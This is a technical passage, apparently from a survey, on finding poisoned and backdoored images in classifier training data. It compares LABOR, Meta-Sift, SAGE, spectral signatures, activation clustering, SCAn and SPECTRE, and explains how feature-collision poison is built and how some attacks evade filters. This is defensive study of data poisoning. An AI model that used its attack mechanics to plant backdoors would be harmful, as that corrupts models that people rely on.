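The grouping is the weak part, because it is right for only about 82.5% of CIFAR-10 images. In a test with 500 poisoned images, LABOR removed 5,253 images, so at least 4,753 of them were clean and precision was below 10%. Even so, after retraining, the attack success rate fell from 99.67% to 11.70%, and accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.3 percentage points. On a harder set of 100,000 images in 200 classes, LABOR removed 28,579 images, including at least 18,579 clean ones, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

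Luo and colleagues evaluate the method by how the retrained model behaves, which is a poor measure of how much poison remains. In one test, 10% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, with each class's poisoned images labeled as the next class. LABOR removed 4,732 images. Since 5,000 were poisoned, at least 268 remained even if every removal was correct. The attack success rate still fell below 10%, but that result may not hold for a different model trained on the same "cleaned" data.

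LABOR does not work on clean-label poison, because a poisoned image of a truck labeled "truck" belongs in the truck group. Luo and colleagues recommend pairing LABOR with a different filter for such attacks.

### One poisoned image in a trusted set of 100

The label-probability check and the frequency detector both start from images believed to be clean. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists defences that need 100 such images, several that need 1,000, and one that needs 20% of the training data by default (10,000 images for CIFAR-10). *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) gives crowdsourced video as a case with no safe source of clean images, because someone would have to monitor the filming and uploading to be sure the images were clean.

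An alternative is to draw images from the collection and inspect them. If 1% of the collection is poisoned, the probability that 100 random images include at least one poisoned image is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At the error rates Zeng and colleagues measured, the probability for 100 images approved by eye is about 11% if the poisoned images have wrong labels, but about 61% for image-only poison.

Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of such a mistake on five defences that rely on a trusted set.

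| Defence and what the score measures | Trusted images | Poisoned ones among them | Score with a clean trusted set | Score with the contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: detection rate | 100 | 1 | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD, which looks for backdoored models: ability to rank them above clean ones (guessing gives 50%) | 1,000 | 10 | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse, which removes a backdoor: remaining attack success | 1,000 | 30 | 18.83% | 62.67% |
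| I-BAU, which removes a backdoor: remaining attack success | 1,000 | 8 | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| MW-Net, which trains on data with wrong labels: accuracy | 100 | 20 | 91.18% | 81.84% |

A single poisoned image made the frequency detector almost useless. The detector probably learns the trigger as a sign of a clean image, because its training data includes many kinds of altered images but contains this trigger only in an image marked "clean".

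The penalty is not always 3.11%. In another of the paper's tests, the researchers drew the 100 trusted images at random from a collection in which 5% were poisoned, so typically about five would be poisoned. Detection of the patch trigger was 44.88%, compared with 89.27% with a clean trusted set. For four other triggers, it ranged from 0.23% to 53.42%. None of these results is much better than flagging half the images at random, and most are worse.

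The defences also differ in how much contamination they tolerate. Zeng and colleagues summarise the results by saying that less than 1% poison causes severe damage, but only the I-BAU test used so little. MW-Net lost about nine points of accuracy, a serious drop but not a collapse, when a fifth of its trusted images were mislabelled.

### Simple ways to pick clean images

If people can't assemble a clean trusted set, software might be able to. A curator needs only a few hundred images that are certainly clean, so software could give every image an outlier score and keep those with the lowest scores. Zeng and colleagues tried several such scores on CIFAR-10.

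Distance to the class average measures how much an image differs, pixel by pixel, from the average of all images with the same label. Early training loss measures how wrong the model's prediction for an image is after a few passes through the data. An image with a low early loss is suspect because networks learn most backdoors quickly. Self-influence estimates how much an image affects the model's loss on that same image.

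The table shows how many of the 100 images selected from the target class were clean.

| Attack | Random choice | Distance to class average | Early training loss | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats labeled "dog" | 83.3 | 92 | 69.0 | 72.0 |
| Narcissus (clean-label backdoor) | 90 | 90 | 82.0 | 88.3 |
| Poison Frogs (clean-label, one target image) | 90 | 90 | 92.4 | 91.7 |
| *BadNets* (trigger and wrong label) | 66.7 | 63 | 67.0 | 70.3 |

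Each score did worse than random choice on at least one attack, and none came close to the purity that the frequency detector needs. Self-influence also took about seven hours of computing, including training the model it depends on. A variant of the first score measured distance from an artificial class average that the researchers reconstructed from a trained model. Against Narcissus, all 100 images that this variant selected as clean were poisoned. A score based on spectral signatures, a method for finding outliers in a model's features, was also inconsistent.

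Early training loss fails on wrong labels because it treats images that are hard to learn as clean, and a cat labeled "dog" with no trigger on it is hard to learn. In another test, a fifth of all CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, and about 90% of the images this score selected as clean were mislabeled. A different type of attack can be enough to defeat such a score, even if the attacker doesn't know about it.

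### How Meta-Sift searches for a clean subset

Like the label-probability check, Zeng and colleagues' alternative, Meta-Sift, relies on the fact that a model trained only on clean images gives a poisoned image's label a low probability. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a label with a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.1 and one with 1% has a loss of 4.6. Meta-Sift has no trusted set, so it looks for the division of the data that makes this loss as large as possible.

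Suppose the images labeled "speed limit" include one stop sign with a yellow square. If a model trains on everything else, it will call the held-out picture a stop sign, and the loss will be high. If a genuine speed-limit sign is held out, a model trained on the remainder will probably get it right, and the loss will be low. The division with the highest loss should therefore put the poison in the held-out part. For a training part *B*, the method seeks to maximise

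the sum of *L*(*θ*(*B*), *z*) over all images *z* outside *B*,

where *θ*(*B*) is the model obtained by training on *B* and *L* is the loss. *B* must contain equally many images from each class and at least half of the data. This last condition assumes that poisoned images are a minority. Otherwise a model could train on the poison and treat the clean images as the odd ones out.

Trying every division is impossible, since even 100 images can be split into two labeled halves in about 10²⁹ ways. Meta-Sift approximates the search instead.

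1. It trains a model on all the data for one pass, with every image counting fully.
2. In a second pass, a small additional network gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, based on the image's loss. The model trains on the weighted images, and the method adjusts the small network to raise the total loss of the images with low weights.
3. It repeats the procedure several times from different random starting points (five in the main timings), which gives several models with their own weighting networks.
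4. It randomly crops, rotates, flips and blurs the images and has each model weight a different altered version. An image that keeps a high weight throughout is more likely to be clean.
5. It averages the weights and selects the highest-weighted images in each class.

### The claim of 100% precision

Zeng and colleagues selected 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 under each of 12 attacks, three times per attack, and report 100% precision, meaning that none of the selected images were poisoned. They got the same result on traffic signs, faces and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet, leaving out some attacks that did not work or did not apply to those datasets. With the selected images as its trusted set, the frequency detector caught 88.54% of the patched images, almost as many as with a set known to be clean.

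The 100% result is strong but narrower than it sounds. When an attack poisons only one of ten classes, only 100 of the 1,000 selected images come from that class, and the other 900 could hardly have been poisoned. Some tests also used so little poison that a clean selection is weak evidence. If 1% of a class is poisoned, 100 random images from it will all be clean 37% of the time. The tests with 40% poison are much more convincing, because a random selection would have contained about 40 poisoned images per hundred. Meta-Sift failed at 50% poison, where its assumption of a clean majority no longer holds, and roughly 12% to 32% of the images it selected from the affected classes were poisoned.

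Zeng and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by adding noise to poisoned images so that the method would give them high weights. The noise worked against the models they had already trained, but when they reran the method on the altered data, it selected only clean images. The noise also ruined the clean-label backdoor attack, cutting its success rate from 100% to below 10%. The *BadNets* attack still succeeded around 90% of the time, so it is the better test of the method. They leave open whether someone could design a successful attack on the method.

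Meta-Sift can reliably select only about 5% of a collection, which is enough for a trusted set but too little to train a good model. The other 95% is not necessarily poisoned. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* points out that using Meta-Sift's weights to flag poisoned images requires knowing the poison rate or guessing a threshold.

Later work still treats Zeng and colleagues' method as a leading one. *Q-Detection* (2025) calls it the state of the art but objects to how much computation it needs. Zeng and colleagues report a time of about 500 seconds for CIFAR-10, though they acknowledge high memory use. *Q-Detection* proposes a quantum-computing alternative, so it has a reason to emphasize this drawback. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) runs the test on models built on a pretrained feature extractor, using seven poisoning attacks and four more designed to evade the defence, and counts the poisoned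 images that each method selects as clean. Results of this kind are more relevant to a curator who starts from a pretrained extractor, because the original 100% comes from ordinary supervised training.

### Trusted sets that include known poison

Han and colleagues approach the purity problem differently. Their method, SAGE, uses a small set of images that an expert has individually verified, some as clean and some as poisoned, so a poisoned image found during verification becomes useful evidence.

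SAGE compares each remaining image with the verified ones, using a feature extractor trained on a separate dataset. The image's score is a weighted average,

score = Σ *wⱼgⱼ* / Σ *wⱼ*,

where *gⱼ* is 1 for a verified poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and the weight *wⱼ* grows with similarity. If the similar poisoned images have a total weight of 3 and the clean ones a total of 1, the score is 0.75. There is no classifier to train on the verified images, which avoids the problem that a few dozen examples are too few to train one.

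In CIFAR-10 tests with three clean-label attacks on single target images, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the data, or fewer than 1,000 images. At least 48% of the discarded images were therefore poisoned, which is unusually precise for poison that alters only the images. Han and colleagues found that spreading the verified clean images across the classes mattered more than having many of them.

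The first few poisoned examples are hard to get, since people rarely recognise image-only poison by eye. Han and colleagues suggest forensic work and incident response as sources, so SAGE is better suited to cleaning up after someone has discovered an attack than to finding the first sign of one.

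## Looking for outliers in the features of a trained model

A curator can also train an ordinary classifier on the whole suspect collection, poison included, and then look for images with unusual features. The model will learn any backdoor in the data, which usually makes the poisoned images easier to find, and the curator can discard the model afterwards.

### Why training on the poison can expose it

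A one-pixel trigger changes about 0.1% of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, far less than the ordinary differences between two photographs. But if a truck with a trigger is labeled "deer" during training, the network can match that label only by giving the trigger enough weight to override the wheels and cab. The trigger therefore makes a large difference to the image's features in the later layers. Clean pictures of deer differ less from each other in those layers, because training never requires the network to distinguish a deer on grass from a deer on snow.

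To measure how much a trigger can dominate a network's classifications, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, trained networks on a poisoned traffic-sign dataset, then pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to none of the classes. The networks put at least 98.7% of these images in the target class, even when all the poisoned training images came from a single class of sign. In feature space, poisoned images from two different classes partly overlapped but were separate from the clean images of the target class.

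Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, suggest another reason for the separation. A stop sign with a sticker still has many features of a stop sign, and the network has learned to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs. This can't explain why clean-label poison separates, because those images belong to the target class.

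The same statistics mostly fail on raw pixels. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, tried their filter on the images themselves and found the signal too weak, even without the random flips and shifts that move a trigger around during training. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tried to split the images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into clean and poisoned groups by their pixels. With 10% of each class poisoned, the split was right for 58.6% of images, whereas calling every image clean would have been right for 90%. Splitting by features from a trained network was right for almost 100%. Splitting by pixels worked better when a third of each class was poisoned (90.8%), but few attackers need to poison that many images.

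### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues' filter works through the data one class at a time.

1. Train a network on the whole collection.
2. Take all the images with one label and record their features from a late layer of the network.
3. Subtract the average of these features from each image's features, so that the class is centred on zero.
4. Find the direction in which the centred features spread the most.
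5. Give each image an outlier score, which is the square of its position along that direction.
6. Remove the images with the highest scores. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the curator expects.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what remains.

In symbols, an image *x* with features *R*(*x*) has the score

((*R*(*x*) − *R̄*) · *v*)²,

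where *R̄* is the class average and *v* is the direction of greatest spread. The method relies on the fact that a distant group of poisoned images stretches the class towards itself, so *v* tends to point at the group. Simpler scores didn't work as well. When Tran and colleagues measured only the overall size of each image's features, or its position along a random direction, the clean and poisoned images overlapped too much.

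They tested the filter on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, using mislabelled images with small triggers such as a single pixel or an X. When they added 500 poisoned images to a class, the filter left at most 7 of them in tests with their main type of network. When they added 250, it left between 0 and 57. Even in the worst of these cases, retraining after filtering cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. A network trained on clean data made the same mistake 1.2% of the time.

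The filter also worked on an unusually varied class. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and added poisoned cars to it. In all eight tests, the filter removed every poisoned image.

The filter also removes many clean images, because it removes the same number from every class. A curator who expects up to 250 poisoned images would delete 375 from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in total. Even if all 250 are in one class and the filter catches every one, only 6.7% of the deleted images are poisoned. Losing the clean images did little harm to the retrained networks, whose accuracy on clean images stayed at around 92% to 93%, but the flags are a poor guide to which images an attacker supplied.

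Choosing a layer is also difficult. Tran and colleagues report results for the layer where the filter removed the most poison on average, though several other late layers also worked. They could compare layers because they knew which images were poisoned, but a curator would not know this.

### How far apart the groups have to be

Tran and colleagues proved that the filter separates the two groups if their averages are far enough apart. Let *ε* be the share of the class that is poisoned, and let *σ*² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The condition is

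squared distance between the two averages ≥ 6*σ*²/*ε*.

If this condition holds, there is a cutoff along the direction of greatest spread with less than a fraction *ε* of the clean images above it and less than a fraction *ε* of the poisoned images below it.

With 5% poison, the proof requires a squared distance of at least 6*σ*²/0.05 = 120*σ*², so the averages must be at least about 11*σ* apart. With 1% poison, the required squared distance rises to 600*σ*², and the gap more than doubles to about 24.5*σ*. For a single poisoned image among 5,000, as in some targeted attacks, the required gap is about 173*σ*. Filters that compare an image with its nearest neighbours are better suited to that case.

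A made-up example with only two features shows why small groups are harder to find. Suppose the clean images of a class are centred on (0, 0), with a variance of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically. Poisoned images make up 5% of the class, have the same variances, and are centred at a distance *d* directly above. Adding them leaves the horizontal variance at 3 and raises the vertical variance to

1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × *d*² = 1 + 0.0475*d*².

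The vertical direction has the greatest spread only if 0.0475*d*² is more than 2, which means that *d* has to exceed about 6.5.

At *d* = 8, the vertical variance is 4.04, so the filter scores images by their vertical position. The average of the whole class is (0, 0.4), so an image at the centre of the poisoned group scores (8 − 0.4)², or about 58, while a clean image at (0, 2) scores about 2.6.

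At *d* = 6, the vertical variance is 2.71, so the filter scores images by their horizontal position instead. An image at the centre of the poisoned group scores 0, and a clean image at (4, 0) scores 16. The filter therefore deletes clean images from the left and right edges of the class and leaves nearly all the poison, even though the poisoned group is six standard deviations from the clean one. With 1% poison, the filter fails in this way at any distance below about 14.

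With *σ*² = 3 and *ε* = 0.05, the proof requires a distance of 19, while this example needs only 6.5, because the proof has to hold for groups of any shape. Real data can also fall well short of the condition and still be easy to filter. In one of Tran and colleagues' experiments, adding poisoned planes to the "bird" class moved the class average by 6.2. If they added 500 planes, as in many of their tests, the squared distance between the two groups was about 4,600. Given the spread they report for clean birds, the condition would require at least 18,800. Yet in every test of that size on the same type of network, the filter removed at least 493 of the 500 poisoned images. A curator also can't check the condition, because that would require knowing which images are poisoned.

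### Activation clustering

The filter by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues also works class by class, but it looks for two groups instead of one direction. It takes the features from the network's last hidden layer and reduces them to ten numbers per image, because distances become less informative when there are thousands of numbers. It then splits the class in two with the standard *k*-means method, which places two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The filter treats the images in the smaller group as suspected poison.

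Because *k*-means always returns two groups, even a clean class of speed-limit signs will split, perhaps into bright and dark photographs. The curator therefore needs a way to decide whether the smaller group is poison, and Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tried several.

The check that takes the least work is comparing the sizes of the two groups in each class. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the smaller group usually held about 15% of the images, while clean classes split more evenly. But two clean classes split 30/70, so a rule that deletes any group below 35% of its class, a setting used in later tests, would have removed 30% of the images in each.

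Another option is the silhouette score, which is high when images lie much closer to their own group than to the other one. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33, and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11. The ranges overlap, so no threshold gets every class right. Poisoning a class never lowered its score, but a curator has only one version of the class and can't compare the two.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues recommend training a new network without the suspect group and having it classify that group. They then divide the number of images it assigns to their given label by the number it assigns to the most common other class. They treat the group as poisoned if this ratio is below 1. For example, when the class "0" contained poisoned images, the new network labelled 1% of the suspect group "0" and 90% as the digit the images really showed, a ratio of about 0.01. Across all their tests,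 the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

This test separates the groups very well, but it requires another round of training and depends on the poisoned images having wrong labels. If the suspect group consists of correctly labeled trucks with a trigger added, a network that never saw the trigger will probably classify most of them as trucks, and the ratio will make the group look clean.

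The curator can also inspect a whole group at a glance instead of image by image. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues shrink the images in a group and arrange them in a mosaic, or average them into one picture. The mosaic of one suspect group labeled as speed limits showed stop signs with sticky notes on them.

The published results showed about 100% accuracy on both digits and traffic signs, whether the poisoned images came from one class or several. However, the attacker poisoned at least 10% of a class in every test. Smaller groups of poisoned images are harder to separate, as with spectral signatures. In the two-feature example, a plain two-way split separates the poison only if doing so reduces the distances within the groups more than cutting the clean images in half would. If the clean images follow a bell curve, *d* must be more than about 6.3 with 5% poison and about 14 with 1%. *An Overview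 of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that subtle triggers can leave the groups poorly separated, and gives single-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 as an example.

### SCAn: what ordinary variation looks like

Activation clustering examines each class separately, so it can't determine whether a split is larger than the normal variation within a class. Tang and colleagues' filter, SCAn, estimates that normal variation from all the classes together.

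It treats an image's features as the sum of two parts,

features = identity + variation.

All images in a class share the same identity, and the variation differs from image to image. In face recognition, the identity is the person, and the variation includes pose, lighting and expression. SCAn assumes that the variation follows the same pattern in every class. People smile and turn their heads in similar ways, so images of one person show roughly how much the features of another person's images should vary.

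A poisoned class breaks this pattern because it contains images of two identities, such as real speed-limit signs and stop signs with stickers. SCAn looks for such classes.

1. It estimates the pattern of variation, and how identities differ between classes, from a small trusted set.
2. For each class in the training data, it calculates how well a single identity plus normal variation fits the features.
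3. It then fits two identities to the same class. It starts by assigning the images to two groups at random, then alternates between estimating each group's identity and reassigning the images until the groups are stable.
4. It flags the class if two identities fit much better than one.

Two identities always fit at least as well as one, so the test depends on how much the fit improves. A gap between the groups counts for more in a direction where normal images vary little. In the two-feature example, a vertical gap of 6 counts as 6²/1 = 36, while a horizontal gap of 6 counts as 6²/3 = 12.

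Tang and colleagues designed SCAn partly to catch backdoors that work only on images from one class. For example, a trigger might make a face-recognition system identify one employee as the chief executive, but have no effect on anyone else. The network's output then has to depend on both the trigger and the person, which brings the poisoned images closer to the clean ones. In Tang and colleagues' tests on traffic signs, activation clustering could not reliably distinguish the poisoned class from clean classes.

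The shared-variation assumption is plausible for faces and traffic signs. Tang and colleagues believe it holds for many other tasks, but it seems less plausible for a dataset like CIFAR-10, since trucks and frogs don't vary in the same ways. SCAn is the only one of the four filters that needs a trusted set. Tang and colleagues tried sets of 1% to 10% of the training data, which would be 500 to 5,000 images for CIFAR-10.

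### SPECTRE: removing the ordinary spread first

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that spectral signatures often fail when there are enough poisoned images to plant a backdoor but too few to determine the direction of greatest spread. They tested a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 and measured the attack success rate after filtering and retraining.

| Poisoned images | No filter | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
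|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, using either of the two older filters was worse than using no filter. Hayase and colleagues explain that spectral signatures had removed clean images and left the poisoned ones, as in the example with *d* = 6. Activation clustering failed even though they specified which of its two groups to remove images from. The results for 250 images look worse than those Tran and colleagues reported, which shows how much the outcome can depend on the trigger and training run.

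SPECTRE corrects for the ordinary spread of the clean images before it looks for outliers. If the curator knew that the clean images in the two-feature example had variances of 3 and 1, she could divide every horizontal position by √3 to give the clean images a variance of 1 in both directions. Statisticians call this rescaling whitening. At *d* = 6, the whole class would then have variances of 1 horizontally and 2.71 vertically, so the vertical direction would have the greatest spread and the poison would stand out.

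However, the curator can measure only the mixture of clean and poisoned images. If she whitens with the spread of the mixture, she also divides the vertical positions by √2.71, so both variances become 1 and no direction stands out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) explains that, in general, all directions look alike after ordinary whitening, so a search for the one that leads to the poison does no better than chance.

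SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate, which a small share of outliers cannot shift far. Its full procedure for a class is as follows.

1. Keep only the directions in which the features spread the most, typically some tens of them.
2. Make a robust estimate of the average and spread of the clean images.
3. Whiten all the images with that estimate.
4. Give each image an outlier score and remove the highest-scoring ones, again 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned images.

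The first step is necessary because the number of images needed for a reliable robust estimate grows with the square of the number of features. The networks in these tests produced 4,096 features, which squared is about 17 million, and each class had only 5,000 clean images. Keeping too many directions makes the estimate unreliable, but keeping too few can discard the one that reveals the poison. No fixed number worked for every attack, so SPECTRE tries many and uses the one that gives the highest average outlier score after whitening. It identifies the poisoned class in the same way. Hayase and colleagues report that it identified the right class for every attack with a success rate above 33%.

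The score itself comes from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). Despite the name, it needs no quantum computer. Scoring images by a single direction, as spectral signatures do, can miss outliers that lie in several different directions. Scoring them by their total distance from the centre includes many directions that contain only noise. The quantum entropy score is a compromise, a weighted average of an image's squared positions in all directions. In SPECTRE, the weight of a direction with variance *λ* after whitening is proportional to

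exp(4(*λ* − 1)/(*λ*max − 1)),

where *λ*max is the largest variance in any direction. The widest direction gets about 55 times the weight of one with the normal variance of 1, and a direction halfway between them gets about 7 times the weight.

Hayase and colleagues tested whether SPECTRE needed each of its parts. With 125 images carrying the one-pixel trigger, it removed none without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening. In a test with 500 poisoned images, SPECTRE left 118 in the data when it scored images by the widest direction alone, and none when it used the quantum entropy score.

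SPECTRE also caught the kind of clean-label poison that Turner and colleagues designed. In one test with 125 such images, spectral signatures removed 1, activation clustering 17, and SPECTRE all 125. Hayase and colleagues based the number of images each filter removed on the true number of poisoned images, which a curator would not know.

### Six standard attacks on CIFAR-10

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, compared all four filters under the same conditions. They put 150 poisoned images in one class of CIFAR-10, about 0.3% of the training set and 3% of that class. The table shows the detection rates.

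| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* (patch) | 98.0% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| Blended overlay | 53.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.4% |
| ISSBA (trigger varies with the image) | 63.5% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 100.0% |
| Dynamic (trigger varies with the image) | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| Clean-label | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
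| Trigger that works on one class only | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Clean images wrongly removed | 4.2–4.4% | 0.0–7.1% | 0.0–4.9% | 0.2% |

SPECTRE was clearly the best. It also had a far lower false-alarm rate than spectral signatures, mainly because it removes images only from the class it flags as poisoned. Removing 225 images from one class gives a precision of at most 67%, compared with at most 6.7% when 225 are removed from each of ten classes.

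Activation clustering ranged from catching all the poison to catching none. Each figure is an average over three training runs, so figures near 33% and 67% probably mean that the filter caught all the poison in one or two runs and none in the others. A curator who trains only one model could get either outcome. Training several models from different random starting points and comparing the results would reduce the risk of missing the poison.

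These results are somewhat generous to the filters. Random changes to the images during training, such as flips and crops, can strongly affect the features, so Qi and colleagues trained with and without them and reported whichever result was better for the defence. A curator wouldn't know which to choose. The six attacks were also not the hardest for this kind of filter to detect. Tang and colleagues had designed one of them, the trigger that works on only one class, to evade such filters, yet SCAn and SPECTRE still caught all of its poisoned images. Attacks that Qi and colleagues built to blend poisoned images into their class got past all four filters.

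Removing most of the poison didn't always remove the backdoor. Spectral signatures caught 94.4% of the 150 poisoned images in the clean-label attack, leaving about 8 on average, but the attack still succeeded 40.8% of the time after retraining. Against ISSBA, the same filter left about 55 images, and the success rate fell to 1.1%. A curator can therefore infer little about the remaining danger from the number of missed images without also knowing the type of attack.

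Detection was usually easier when there were more poisoned images. With 300 instead of 150, activation clustering caught 85.3% of the overlay images, up from zero, though it also deleted 16.1% of the clean images. SCAn's detection rate on the same attack rose from 0% to 94.7%. But for ISSBA, activation clustering still caught nothing, and the detection rate of spectral signatures fell from 63.5% to 19.3%.

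Qi and colleagues also ran the filters on a CIFAR-10 set with no poison. Activation clustering and SCAn removed nothing. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE always remove a preset number of images, so they deleted 15% and 1.5% of the set, respectively, and a curator cannot use either to confirm that a collection is clean.

### Traffic signs and larger photographs

The ranking on CIFAR-10 did not hold on other data. Qi and colleagues repeated some of the tests on German traffic signs, with 0.5% of the training set poisoned for the patch attack and 0.3% for the others.

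| Attack on traffic signs | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* (patch) | 100.0% | 97.7% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Blended overlay | 70.9% | 84.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Dynamic | 96.2% | 75.9% | 84.8% | 0.0% |
| Trigger that works on one class only | 97.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean images wrongly removed | 17.8–25.2% | 2.3–6.9% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1–0.3% |

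SPECTRE missed every poisoned image in three of the four attacks. It removes images only from the class with the highest score, so it probably picked the wrong class in those three. The choice may be harder here because there are 43 classes of sign instead of ten, and the classes differ in size. Removing images from several high-scoring classes would reduce this risk but would also remove more clean images.

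The spectral signatures filter looks much better in this table, but it deleted about a fifth of the clean data. It removes its quota of images from every class, so the loss of clean data grows with the number of classes. For the patch attack, at most about 2% of the removed images were poisoned.

SCAn's failure on the trigger that works on only one class is the most surprising result, because Tang and colleagues designed the filter with that attack in mind and named traffic signs as a suitable task. Qi and colleagues used a fixed threshold for deciding when two identities fit much better than one, and a different threshold might have done better. But a curator would have to choose the threshold without knowing which images were poisoned.

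The results changed again on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, where Qi and colleagues tested an overlay and a patch. SPECTRE caught all the poison in both tests, though it also deleted 9.9% of the clean images in the patch test. Spectral signatures caught 21.4% of the overlay images and 70.2% of the patched ones. Activation clustering and SCAn caught none.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) also found that SPECTRE's reliability varied between datasets. The paper studied distillation, which condenses a large training set into a small number of synthetic images. SPECTRE does well on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but its scores did not separate poisoned images from clean ones in the distilled version. Distilled images look little like photographs, so this result may not apply to an ordinary collection.

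Curators can use existing public code for these filters. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues released activation clustering in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, Hayase and colleagues published their code, and BackdoorBench implements SCAn as *detection pretrain.scan*. Because the results vary so much, it makes sense to run more than one filter and to test each on images like the curator's own, with known poison added.

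Researchers still use the two filters from 2018 as standard baselines. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) studies five defences on compressed models, including activation clustering and a spectral check. Its spectral check judges a whole model instead of ranking images. It divides the variance in the widest direction by the total variance in all other directions and flags the model if the ratio is too high.

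*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) applies spectral outlier scores to a quantum neural network trained on handwritten digits. A clean reference image scored 0.122, and the poisoned images of *BadNets* scored 0.205, so the older attack still stood out. The paper's own attack, whose trigger varies from image to image, scored 0.101. A curator who removed the highest-scoring images first would delete clean images like the reference before poisoned ones with that score.

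## Poisoned images optimised to match another image's features

People use the phrase "feature-space attack" for two different ways of altering an image's features. An attacker may move the features close to those of a different image to make the poison work, or keep them among those of the image's own class to hide the poison from filters. These goals conflict because an altered stop sign with the features of a speed-limit sign is an outlier among stop signs, at least in the model that the attacker used. Feature collision and hidden-trigger attacks both move features towards another image, so the right filter may find their poison easily even when it is very hard for a person to see.

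### The two terms of feature collision

In one of Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, the attacker wants the finished model to classify a particular photograph of a fish as a dog. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a dog, alters it, and adds it to the training set, where it carries the correct label "dog". The altered picture *x* is the one that minimises

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + *β*‖*x* − *b*‖²,

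where *t* is the fish, *b* is the original dog picture, *f* is the feature extractor and *β* is a weight.

The first term is the squared distance between the features of the altered picture and those of the fish. When it is small, the poison is effective because the model responds to the two pictures in nearly the same way. The second term is the squared pixel-by-pixel difference from the original dog picture. Keeping it small makes the altered picture still look like a dog, so an honest labeller will label it "dog" and a reviewer will agree.

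The weight *β* determines how much changes to the pixels add to the total. In the earlier example, the unaltered stop sign had features (9, 1) and the speed-limit sign (1, 9), so the stop sign scores 8² + 8² = 128 on the first term and 0 on the second. The altered copy at (2, 8) scores only 2 on the first term, so the alteration lowers the total if *β* times the squared pixel change is less than 126. If *β* is high, the best solution barely changes the picture, and its features stay among the stop signs. Lowering *β* allows a closer feature match, but the noise may show.

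Small pixel changes can move features a long way because their effects add up. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (three colour values for each of 1,024 pixels). Suppose a feature is a weighted sum of these numbers and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each number by 2 levels out of 255, in whichever direction raises the feature, increases it by about 61. Random noise of the same strength typically shifts it by only about 1.1, because most of the effects cancel. Both changes look like the same faint grain to a person, if they are visible at all. Real extractors are more complicated than a weighted sum, but when Shafahi and colleagues capped the change at 2 levels, their attack on the dog and fish classifier still succeeded every time.

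### What training does with the collision

The attack works best when the curator keeps a pretrained feature extractor fixed and trains only the last layer, which draws a flat boundary between the classes in feature space. The poisoned image is labelled "dog", but its features lie among those of the fish. Training tilts the boundary until the poisoned image is on the dog side, and the targeted fish image, which lies right beside it in feature space, usually ends up there too. In Shafahi and colleagues' tests, the boundary turned by 23 degrees on average. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with one poisoned image and a different test image as the target. All the attacks succeeded, and the model's median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%.

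The task was unusually easy to attack because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image, however odd. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that a 100% success rate is not generally possible.

Retraining every layer made a single poisoned image ineffective, because the image's features moved back among those of its labeled class. The attack then required many poisoned images made from varied originals, each with a faint copy of the attacked picture blended in. With 50 of them, it succeeded about 60% of the time on a task with birds and dogs. In these tests, training moved the attacked picture's features over to the wrong class and hardly changed the boundary between classes.

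The blended copy is a trace that the simpler attack doesn't leave. Shafahi and colleagues think an auditor is unlikely to flag such images without knowing the attacked picture or seeing the poisoned images side by side. Even without knowing the attacked picture, a curator can display suspect images from a class together and look for the same faint shape in several of them.

Feature collision is also the basis of later attacks with other aims, among them Nightshade, which targets image generators.

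### Triggers that never appear in the training set
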